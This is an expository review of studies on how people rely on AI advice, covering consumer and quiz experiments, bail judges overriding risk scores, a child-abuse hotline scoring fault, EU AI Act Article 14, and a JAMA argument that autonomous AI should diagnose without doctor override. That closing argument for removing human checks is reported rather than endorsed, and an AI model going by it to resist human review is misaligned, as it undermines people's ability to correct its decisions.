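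Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on generative AI and listed some newer aids that reduced over-reliance, including explanations written to help people verify an answer, first-person statements of uncertainty, and the AI's critiques of its own answers. But people who simply become warier of all advice will also accept wrong advice less often, so an experiment has to report how often they accepted correct advice as well.

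### The used-car experiment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) reported both in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, and showed each 16 listings from a German website. Participants used the photographs and specifications to judge whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already decided the correct answers.

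The AI was GPT-5.1, a language model. It assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from both together, and the assessment from both was its overall answer. The researchers chose listings so that the overall answer was right for exactly 75 per cent of cars, both where the two partial assessments agreed and where they disagreed. The advice was therefore no more likely to be right when they agreed.

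One group of sixty people saw only the overall answer. The other three groups also saw the two partial assessments, an explanation, or both. The table gives percentages of all decisions.

| Shown to participants | Followed right advice | Rejected right advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall answer only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
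| With partial assessments | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With an explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With both | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by the last column, because on a yes-or-no question a decision is correct only if the person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. That figure rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. Anyone who had always followed the AI would have scored 75 per cent.

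Across all four groups, people overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of decisions. They rejected correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so overriding lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. They showed some skill, since 32 per cent of their overrides were right, compared with 25 per cent if they had overridden at random. But overriding would have improved their accuracy only if more than half of their overrides had been right.

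Following the AI more often can explain most of the five-point gain. The group with only the overall answer followed it in 64.9 per cent of decisions, and the group with both additions in 74.1 per cent. If the first group had closed that gap by dropping overrides at random, it would have followed right advice in another 6.3 per cent of decisions and wrong advice in another 2.9 per cent, for a gain of about 3.5 points. The remaining 1.6 points could reflect the second group being slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but the experiment couldn't reliably detect a difference of less than about six points between two groups.

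The partial assessments raised the share of people following the AI when it was right from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent, but they also clearly reduced the share rejecting it when it was wrong, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. Explanations raised the share following right advice by about as much, while the share rejecting wrong advice fell only from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Even so, Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between the two.

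The partial assessments did harm only when they agreed about a car. In those cases, seeing them raised the share following right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent but cut the share rejecting wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes. The radiologists who treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own made a similar error.

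People may still be able to learn to use such a signal. The researchers deliberately made disagreement uninformative, and participants never found out which of their decisions were right. In a real system, disagreement might predict errors, and people who saw how their decisions turned out could notice this.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score gives people the AI's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Even a calibrated score, which matches how often the AI is right, isn't always useful. An AI that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help anyone decide which answers to accept. The score can help only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

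Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond to AI advice when its stated confidence does or doesn't match whether the advice is right. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Eight labels were calibrated, seven miscalibrated and five medium.

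This definition is stricter than the usual one. If a weather app gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days and one of them stays dry, the app is calibrated, but Fregosi and colleagues would count its forecast for the dry day as miscalibrated. Even a well-calibrated AI will therefore produce some cases like the misleading ones in their experiment.

After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels, but by only two on those with miscalibrated labels. The error rates here are rough conversions from the reported odds. When people were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its advice a little over a third of the time if the advice was labelled high-confidence, and more than four-fifths of the time if it was labelled low-confidence. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer about three times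 in ten with a high-confidence label and about one time in eight with a low-confidence label.

People were therefore following the label, which helped them only when it matched whether the AI was right. Eight of the 15 high or low labels did, so following them was barely better than tossing a coin. If the labels had been more informative, people who followed them would have seemed excellent at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, although that distinction would have come from the AI. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles.

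Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI seem more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. A shift in response bias toward accepting advice would help people who reject too much good advice, but harm those who already accept too much.

### Explanations that people can check

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the most helpful signal depended on the task. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. They got 37.0 per cent right alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident but left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8 per cent.

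In a second study with 100 students, the AI was right on six of every ten puzzles. Students working alone got about 25 per cent right, and the groups shown the AI's answer got between 54 and 61 per cent. Some of these groups also saw a language model's explanation, a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for each option. None of these additions improved scores significantly over the answer alone. On the puzzles the AI got wrong, students shown probabilities answered 37.5 per cent correctly, compared with 16.2 per cent for those shown explanations. With only 20 students in each group, the differences in this measure fell just short of significance.

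The result was very different when 80 other students answered ten questions from the American law-school entrance test with help from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
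| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations raised the figures in both of the first two columns. A shift in response bias can't explain this, because students who merely accepted more advice would have done worse on the questions the AI got wrong. The students with AI explanations were also the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent.

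Cohen and colleagues suggest that these explanations worked because the questions were verbal too. A reader can compare each step of an argument with the passage it is about, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. Probabilities may have failed because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues interpret their own result in a similar way. The explanations in their study described how the model had assessed a car, but gave buyers no further evidence about the car to check the advice against.

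The law-question result needs repeating on more questions. The 47.5 per cent figure comes from 20 students and only four wrong answers, and the explanations for those four may have had unusually obvious flaws. The two tasks also differed in the AI models used and the quality of the explanations, so the question format may not explain the difference in results.

### Quiz teams with AI teammates

Students and online participants have little experience with the tasks they are given. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced trivia players, in nine teams, who played 24 games with AI teammates. Entrants in an open contest had built the 16 AI agents, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Teams chose two agents at a time, knowing only their nicknames and how they had played so far.

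Each round began with a question that any player, human or AI, could interrupt to answer. A wrong answer could cost the team five points and shut it out of the question, so leaving an AI active was a form of delegation. Teammates who lost faith in an AI could mute it for the rest of the game. One AI lost its team's trust when it interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

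Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active throughout. They achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although they chose the best moment only 9 per cent of the time. They muted too late in 73 per cent of cases. When they muted too early, it was by about ten questions out of 20.

The team that answered the first question correctly then got a three-part bonus question. For each part, the team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8 per cent of the time at first and 81.7 per cent at the end, compared with 59.4 per cent for an AI teammate picked at random. Either the team or one of its AIs had the right answer at the start in 81.2 per cent of cases, so teams did slightly better than if they had always picked the right answer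 when one was available. None of the seven clinical studies came near that standard. No team discussed a question twice without seeing the AIs' answers, so some of the improvement may come from the second discussion.

#### What the low error rates count

Gor and colleagues report an under-reliance rate of 3.9 per cent, based on 998 cases in which the team was wrong at first and the right answer appeared somewhere in the AIs' answers or explanations. Teams kept their wrong answer in about 39 of these cases. The over-reliance rate was 1.7 per cent, based on 666 cases in which the team was right at first. Teams switched to a wrong answer in about 11 of them. The two groups cannot overlap, but they total 1,664 cases, more than the 1,440 bonus answers that the researchers report, so the rates are best treated as approximate.

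Both rates are low partly because they include many cases in which teams had little temptation to make the mistake. In 820 of the 998 cases, the team was unsure of its answer and so had little reason to turn down help. Teams that were confident in a wrong answer kept it 16.9 per cent of the time. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI backed the team's right answer. In the other 62, teams abandoned their right answer eight times, or 12.9 per cent of the time.

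Teams did worst when one AI confirmed their wrong answer and the other offered the right one. They kept the wrong answer in 20 of these 31 cases (64.5 per cent), compared with 2 per cent of the other 967 cases. The 31 cases account for about half of the under-reliance in the tournament. Like the car buyers, the players took agreement as confirmation. They had a better reason to, since their AIs had different builders and often used different models, but one AI's support shouldn't have counted for much when the other disagreed.

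#### What teams trusted

Gor and colleagues also used recordings of the games to work out how teams chose when the AIs disagreed. They looked at 307 revised answers for which at least one of the available options was right. Teams used their own knowledge in three-quarters of these and were right 91 per cent of the time. They relied on the AIs' confidence scores in only about 11 cases and were right in six. Each builder had decided how their agent would express confidence, so a score of 90 per cent could mean quite different things for different agents.

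Explanations were also a mixed guide to whether the AI was right. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation, then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and which explanation the team chose. Ratings of how well the AI had understood the question predicted correctness 76 per cent of the time, and ratings of how coherent its reasoning was did so 72 per cent of the time. Neither rating predicted teams' choices well. The presence of quotation marks (70 per cent) and similarity to the question's wording (66 per cent) were better predictors of those choices, but they were weak signs that the AI was right. Citing specific clues from the question was the only feature that ranked high for predicting both.

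GPT-4o rated understanding and coherence, and it may have rated some explanations highly because it recognised the right answer. If so, these figures overstate how much the players missed.

The teams nevertheless got better at choosing between their AIs. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the rounds. Unlike the car buyers, the players saw how their choices turned out. This is consistent with the pooled experiments, in which explanations were associated with a joint gain only when people also received feedback.

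### AIs that sometimes withhold advice

An AI can also signal doubt by giving no answer, which researchers call *AI abstention*. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people treat an AI's advice after it has sometimes abstained. The study analysed 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, answering alone before they saw any advice. In one group, the AI always gave advice. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the middle of the session. That group's instructions said the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

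The effect of abstention depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 30 per cent who rated themselves highest, 53.3 per cent of the final recommendations led to a change of answer when the AI had earlier abstained, compared with 38.2 per cent when it had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1 per cent after abstention and 73.4 per cent without it, a difference that could be chance. The self-rated experts who always received advice had become less willing to take it as the session went on, so abstention seems to have prevented that decline.

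Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, because self-rated experts found the session less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points. The comparison group also had another reason to tire of the AI, because in cases where the other group got no advice, the AI advised them to switch to a different good option even if their first choice was good. The researchers looked for signs that these disagreements had put people off and found none.

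The experiment measured only people's willingness to accept advice. Every recommendation was sound, so nobody had a chance to catch a bad one. The AI also abstained at random, so people could learn nothing from its abstentions. A real system would abstain when it was unsure, which would make the advice it did give more reliable. As with selective automation, people would then handle the cases where the AI could help least.

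### Giving up "I don't know"

People can abstain too, but most experiments on AI advice make them choose an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline to answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers picked details that the AI, the language model Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

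In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. Later experiments added payment. Participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know", so answering made sense only if they had a better than even chance of being right. The table shows the results of one such experiment, which reminded participants of the payment rule with every question.

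| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Paying people helped a little. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, answered more accurately and declined to answer more often. But at these rates, a paid participant would lose an average of 36 cents over the six questions with the AI available, compared with three cents without it. The pattern was much the same when the AI's answer appeared automatically. In the experiment that asked about confidence, access to the AI raised unpaid participants' average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

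Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no record of the AI's accuracy and never learned the correct answers, and it was fairly reasonable to expect an AI to know about films. When the researchers tested three leading models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Guo and colleagues judge reliance against what an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information. By that standard, much of the participants' deference may not have been over-reliance.

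The share of right answers fell from 28 to 11 per cent, which is harder to excuse. If people had consulted the AI only when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", they would have given more wrong answers but no fewer right ones. Some people must therefore have taken the AI's answer in place of one they knew or could have worked out.

### Better discrimination or more acceptance

The AI's explanations of the law questions are the clearest case of a signal that helped people tell right advice from wrong, since students both accepted more right advice and corrected more of the AI's mistakes. Confidence labels can do the same, but only if they are higher on right answers than on wrong ones, because people follow misleading labels almost as readily as accurate ones. Practice with feedback helped the quiz teams choose better between two AIs, and explanations that cited specific clues also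 seem to have helped. All these signals carry information about whether a particular answer is right, in a form that people can check or that proves reliable with experience.

Showing people the partial assessments of the used cars only shifted their response bias towards acceptance, and the explanations in that experiment probably did little more. Abstention and payment also changed how readily people accepted advice, but those experiments can't show an effect on discrimination, because measuring it requires a mixture of good and bad advice. The financial advice was always sound, and the film advice was almost always wrong.

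## Judges and child-welfare screeners who override a risk score

When a judge wrongly overrides a risk score, a harmless person may wait for trial in jail, or a dangerous one may go free. When a child-welfare screener does so, an abused child may go without help. A car buyer in the pricing experiment lost nothing by wrongly overriding the AI. Judges and screeners are also trained and often know things about a case that the score leaves out, so their overrides might be better than those of people recruited online.

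### What a pretrial risk score predicts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. The score does not measure guilt. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, have used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates the risks of a missed court date and of a new crime on six-level scales and flags a high risk of violent crime. The PSA uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. A separate formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

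These outcomes are crude measures. Associated Press (2019) followed a Dane County defendant whom the PSA had recommended releasing without conditions. He came to court once as required, then missed a 10 a.m. sentencing hearing and arrived that afternoon, blaming a mix-up over the schedule. A missed date can therefore result from confusion as well as flight. Someone who commits a crime and isn't caught is counted as a successful release.

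### The missing outcomes

Researchers can learn how defendants behave on bail only if the judge releases them, whereas researchers comparing a radiologist with an AI can check both against the same reference diagnosis for every scan.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and an algorithm would also release 80, but only 70 people are on both lists. Twelve of the people the judge releases get into trouble, including nine of the shared 70. The judge jailed the other ten people on the algorithm's list, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's total could be anything from nine to 19, so it might be better or worse than the judge's 12. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Guessing the missing outcomes from similar defendants who went free is risky, because the judge may have jailed those ten for a good reason that isn't in the data.

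No one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and this gap in the data can be large enough to make a study useless. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Simply assuming the best and then the worst about everyone in jail would have shown only that between 0 and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

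### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city had developed its own risk score and tested it on local defendants. Judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode the algorithm 12 per cent of the time when it recommended release and 54 per cent of the time when it recommended detention, or 18 per cent overall. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so the researchers could evaluate their decisions on that alone.

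The judges released between about 70 and 95 per cent of defendants. A stricter judge might see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, the alternative was to release the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's overrides is then

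$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people judge $j$ released and $M_{\text{alg}(j)}$ is the rate among the people the algorithm would have released in the same number. A positive value means that the judge did worse.

The second rate includes people who stayed in jail. To estimate it, the researchers used the court's rota, which gave judges working at similar times a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released almost everyone with a score below a given level, so few of those defendants' outcomes were missing. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that level had been released. They repeated this for a range of score levels.

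By this method, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 300 offences a year. These judges would have done better overall to follow the ranking, though that doesn't mean nine in ten overrides were wrong.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points either way. It rests on comparing the misconduct rate among people the judges released, 15.9 per cent, with the estimated rate if everyone had been released, 14.7 per cent. The people in jail would have behaved better than those released if both figures are right, but the second has a margin of error of about two points, so the judges may have chosen about as well as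 chance. Releasing everyone would have increased the number of offences, even if it lowered the rate.

Most judges also did worse than the algorithm in further checks. Judges may care more about violent crime than about missed hearings, but 91 per cent still did worse when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. At least 74 per cent did worse in every group of defendants examined, whether grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

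### What the better judges used

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. Luck can't explain all of the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. The researchers couldn't reliably identify the successful 10 per cent, so they compared the judges most likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others.

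The two groups overrode the algorithm equally often, for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, a law degree and political party didn't predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts outside the algorithm, the kind that matter in a broken-leg case. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings in the report that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

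The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a judge in this group heard the case of a defendant who had been free before trial and now faced a charge such as homicide or rape, the judge released 5.6 percentage points fewer unrelated defendants over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed.

None of this fully accounts for the better judges' success. They beat the algorithm by 1.5 points, and a model of their decisions based on the score and the written report explains almost none of that advantage. Part of it may come from the supervision and conditions they ordered rather than from better prediction. The better judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision and nine points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol, and these measures may have kept people out of trouble.

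Public pressure doesn't seem to make weaker judges better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if it goes wrong, which is a reason to follow the advice whether or not it is accurate.

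### A randomised trial in Dane County

All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so their records can't show whether it improved their decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial in Dane County that could show this, because it randomized whether the judge received the PSA's recommendation in each case. The judge chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free.

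*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation, including when the judge never saw it.

| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
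| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when shown it, and in 69.9 per cent when not. The judge set cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases either way, while the PSA recommended it in more than a third.

Randomisation solves part of the missing-outcome problem. The two groups of defendants were alike, so the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If seeing the PSA led the judge to release two more of these people per hundred, the judge must have set unnecessary bail for two fewer. The researchers could therefore measure the change in both kinds of error without knowing the total of either. They found no significant change. That fits the wider literature. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026)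 conclude that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because the PSA never decided a case. But only the cases where they disagree matter for the comparison. Without seeing the PSA, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail. About a quarter of all defendants in the study were arrested again. If these 195 were typical, about 146 of them would not have been arrested again, so cash bail would have been unnecessary for them. The judge set cash bail for 89 people whom the PSA would have released. Even if all 89 orders were unnecessary, following the PSA would still have led to more unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more careful version of this argument and found that the PSA alone would have produced more unnecessary bail than the judge did, whether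 or not the judge saw the PSA.

How much that matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the judge alone was the better choice if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. At lower ratios, they couldn't tell from the data whether the judge alone was better. They also had Llama 3, a language model from 2024, decide the same cases, and it was harsher than the judge too.

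The results are provisional. They cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) uses the same trial to argue that an experiment's design can change how judges respond to a score. For example, a judge who sees the score in half of cases may respond to it differently from one who sees it in every case.

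### Why the two studies point in different directions

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm did worse than a judge. Much of this conflict may come from differences in how the studies compared them. Angelova and colleagues' bail study held the release rate fixed, so it tested only how well the algorithm ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues' Dane County study tested the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations, including its harsher cut-off.

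The same score can do better in one comparison and worse in the other. For example, suppose 20 of 100 defendants would get into trouble if released.

| | Judge | Score, detaining as many as the judge | Score, at its own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 25 | 25 | 36 |
| Detained unnecessarily | 17 | 15 | 24 |
| Released and got into trouble | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Total mistakes | 29 | 25 | 32 |

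The score ranks people better than the judge does, so it makes fewer mistakes when both detain the same number of people. But if wrongly detaining someone is as bad as wrongly releasing someone, the score's own cut-off is too strict, and the 11 extra detentions make it worse than the judge overall. A court in this position should keep the score and change the cut-off. Nobody has shown that Dane County is in this position, since we can't tell from the trial data how the PSA would do with a more lenient cut-off.

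The studies also used different scores and filled in the missing outcomes differently. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated a line beyond most of their data to get a precise estimate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues made fewer assumptions and got a range of estimates. A single county's results could also reflect unusually good judging, because the mid-Atlantic judges differed so much from one another.

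The findings are also compatible on one point, because showing judges even an accurate score will do little good if they override it in the wrong cases.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether officials override the right cases. Workers at the county's hotline take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each call from 1 to 20 based on the risk that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

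For some time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some put a case on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold.

Workers took the tool into account. After its introduction, the share of calls they screened in stayed at about 45 per cent, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among cases that should have had the mandatory label. They were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They screened in 66 per cent of all the cases it labelled mandatory, but 57 per cent of those it had mislabelled.

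Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls showing a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Of the families investigators then visited, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15 per cent of the others. When the displayed score was too high, workers noticeably corrected for it only in the top range.

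De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information made this possible. Workers heard the call itself and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool showed only a number. A list of the facts behind it might have exposed the fault, or convinced workers they didn't need to check the records.

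The study can't show that anyone noticed a mistake. A worker who weighed both the score and the family's file would follow correct scores more often than wrong ones simply because the correct scores matched the file more often. Using the file this way is still a useful protection against wrong scores, but only if the worker has a separate and accurate source of information. It may not protect staff who have never worked without the tool.

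"Wrong" here also means different from the score the tool should have displayed, which may itself have been a poor prediction. If a correctly calculated score underestimates the danger to a child, the records contain no contradiction for a worker to find. Since investigators visited only the families whom workers screened in, nobody knows how many of the others needed help. The study therefore supports keeping people who can catch faulty inputs. It is much weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that is working properly, which most of the bail judges failed to do.

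### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require this kind of human check. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including some used in policing, the courts and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

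These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis of the proposal by the law firm Kennedys, the delay does not change the duties themselves, and systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

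Article 14 assumes that people who can override a system, and who know they might trust it too much, will make it safer. The hotline evidence supports this assumption for technical faults, provided that overseers have their own information and time to use it. The bail evidence casts doubt on it for routine use. The judges had full authority to override and showed little automation bias, rejecting more than half of the recommendations to detain. But they were poor at telling which recommendations to reject, so warning them not to trust the algorithm too much would probably lead most of them to worse decisions.

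A defender of Article 14 can reply that it aims to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that average accuracy is only part of that. An overseer who makes slightly worse decisions in ordinary cases might still be worth having if they stop a rare disaster. This is a fair argument, but only for a narrower power than a general freedom to override. For example, an agency could let overseers reject a score only when they can point to a wrong input or a decisive missing fact, and it could check their record as Meehl proposed.

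Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether a particular overseer's interventions help, though the differences between bail judges suggest that this matters more than whether an overseer is present. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides will suit everyone, and suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who got into trouble. That feedback would leave out the people a judge had jailed unnecessarily, so judges could become stricter without getting better at choosing whom to release.

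Public opinion is unlikely to ensure that human reviewers examine an algorithm's recommendation carefully. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 people rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. They rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed the difference overall, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case, but only reduced it among Black liberals.

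## The proposal that doctors leave diagnosis to AI

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone may soon do better at diagnosis and several related tasks than either a doctor or a doctor with an AI. If so, a doctor who checked the AI's work would tend to make it worse. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is based on the opposite assumption, that an AI is safer when a person can override it.

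Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House adviser. The Khoslas have money at stake. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company that his son Neal runs. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, an earlier Khosla Ventures essay that Vinod Khosla co-wrote, disclosed his investment in a start-up where doctors supervise AI assistants, and called for experiments that put the AI in control.

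Doctors have a stake in this proposal too. In the survey *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, 65.8 per cent of physicians said they valued their own autonomy more than an AI's clinical efficacy.

### The argument and the American Medical Association's reply

In Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors argue that language models already match or beat doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They also argue that once an AI is consistently better than people at a task, it does better alone than people do when using it. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with an AI did no better than the AI alone. The review shows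 only that the doctors added nothing, not that they made the results worse.

The authors expect the gap to grow, because models will improve while doctors who depend on them lose skill. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. They exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases.

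They also compare medicine with chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017. The comparison is strongest for medical tasks where all the relevant facts are in the record, because the whole board is available to both partners in chess, while a doctor may know something about a patient that the AI has not been given.

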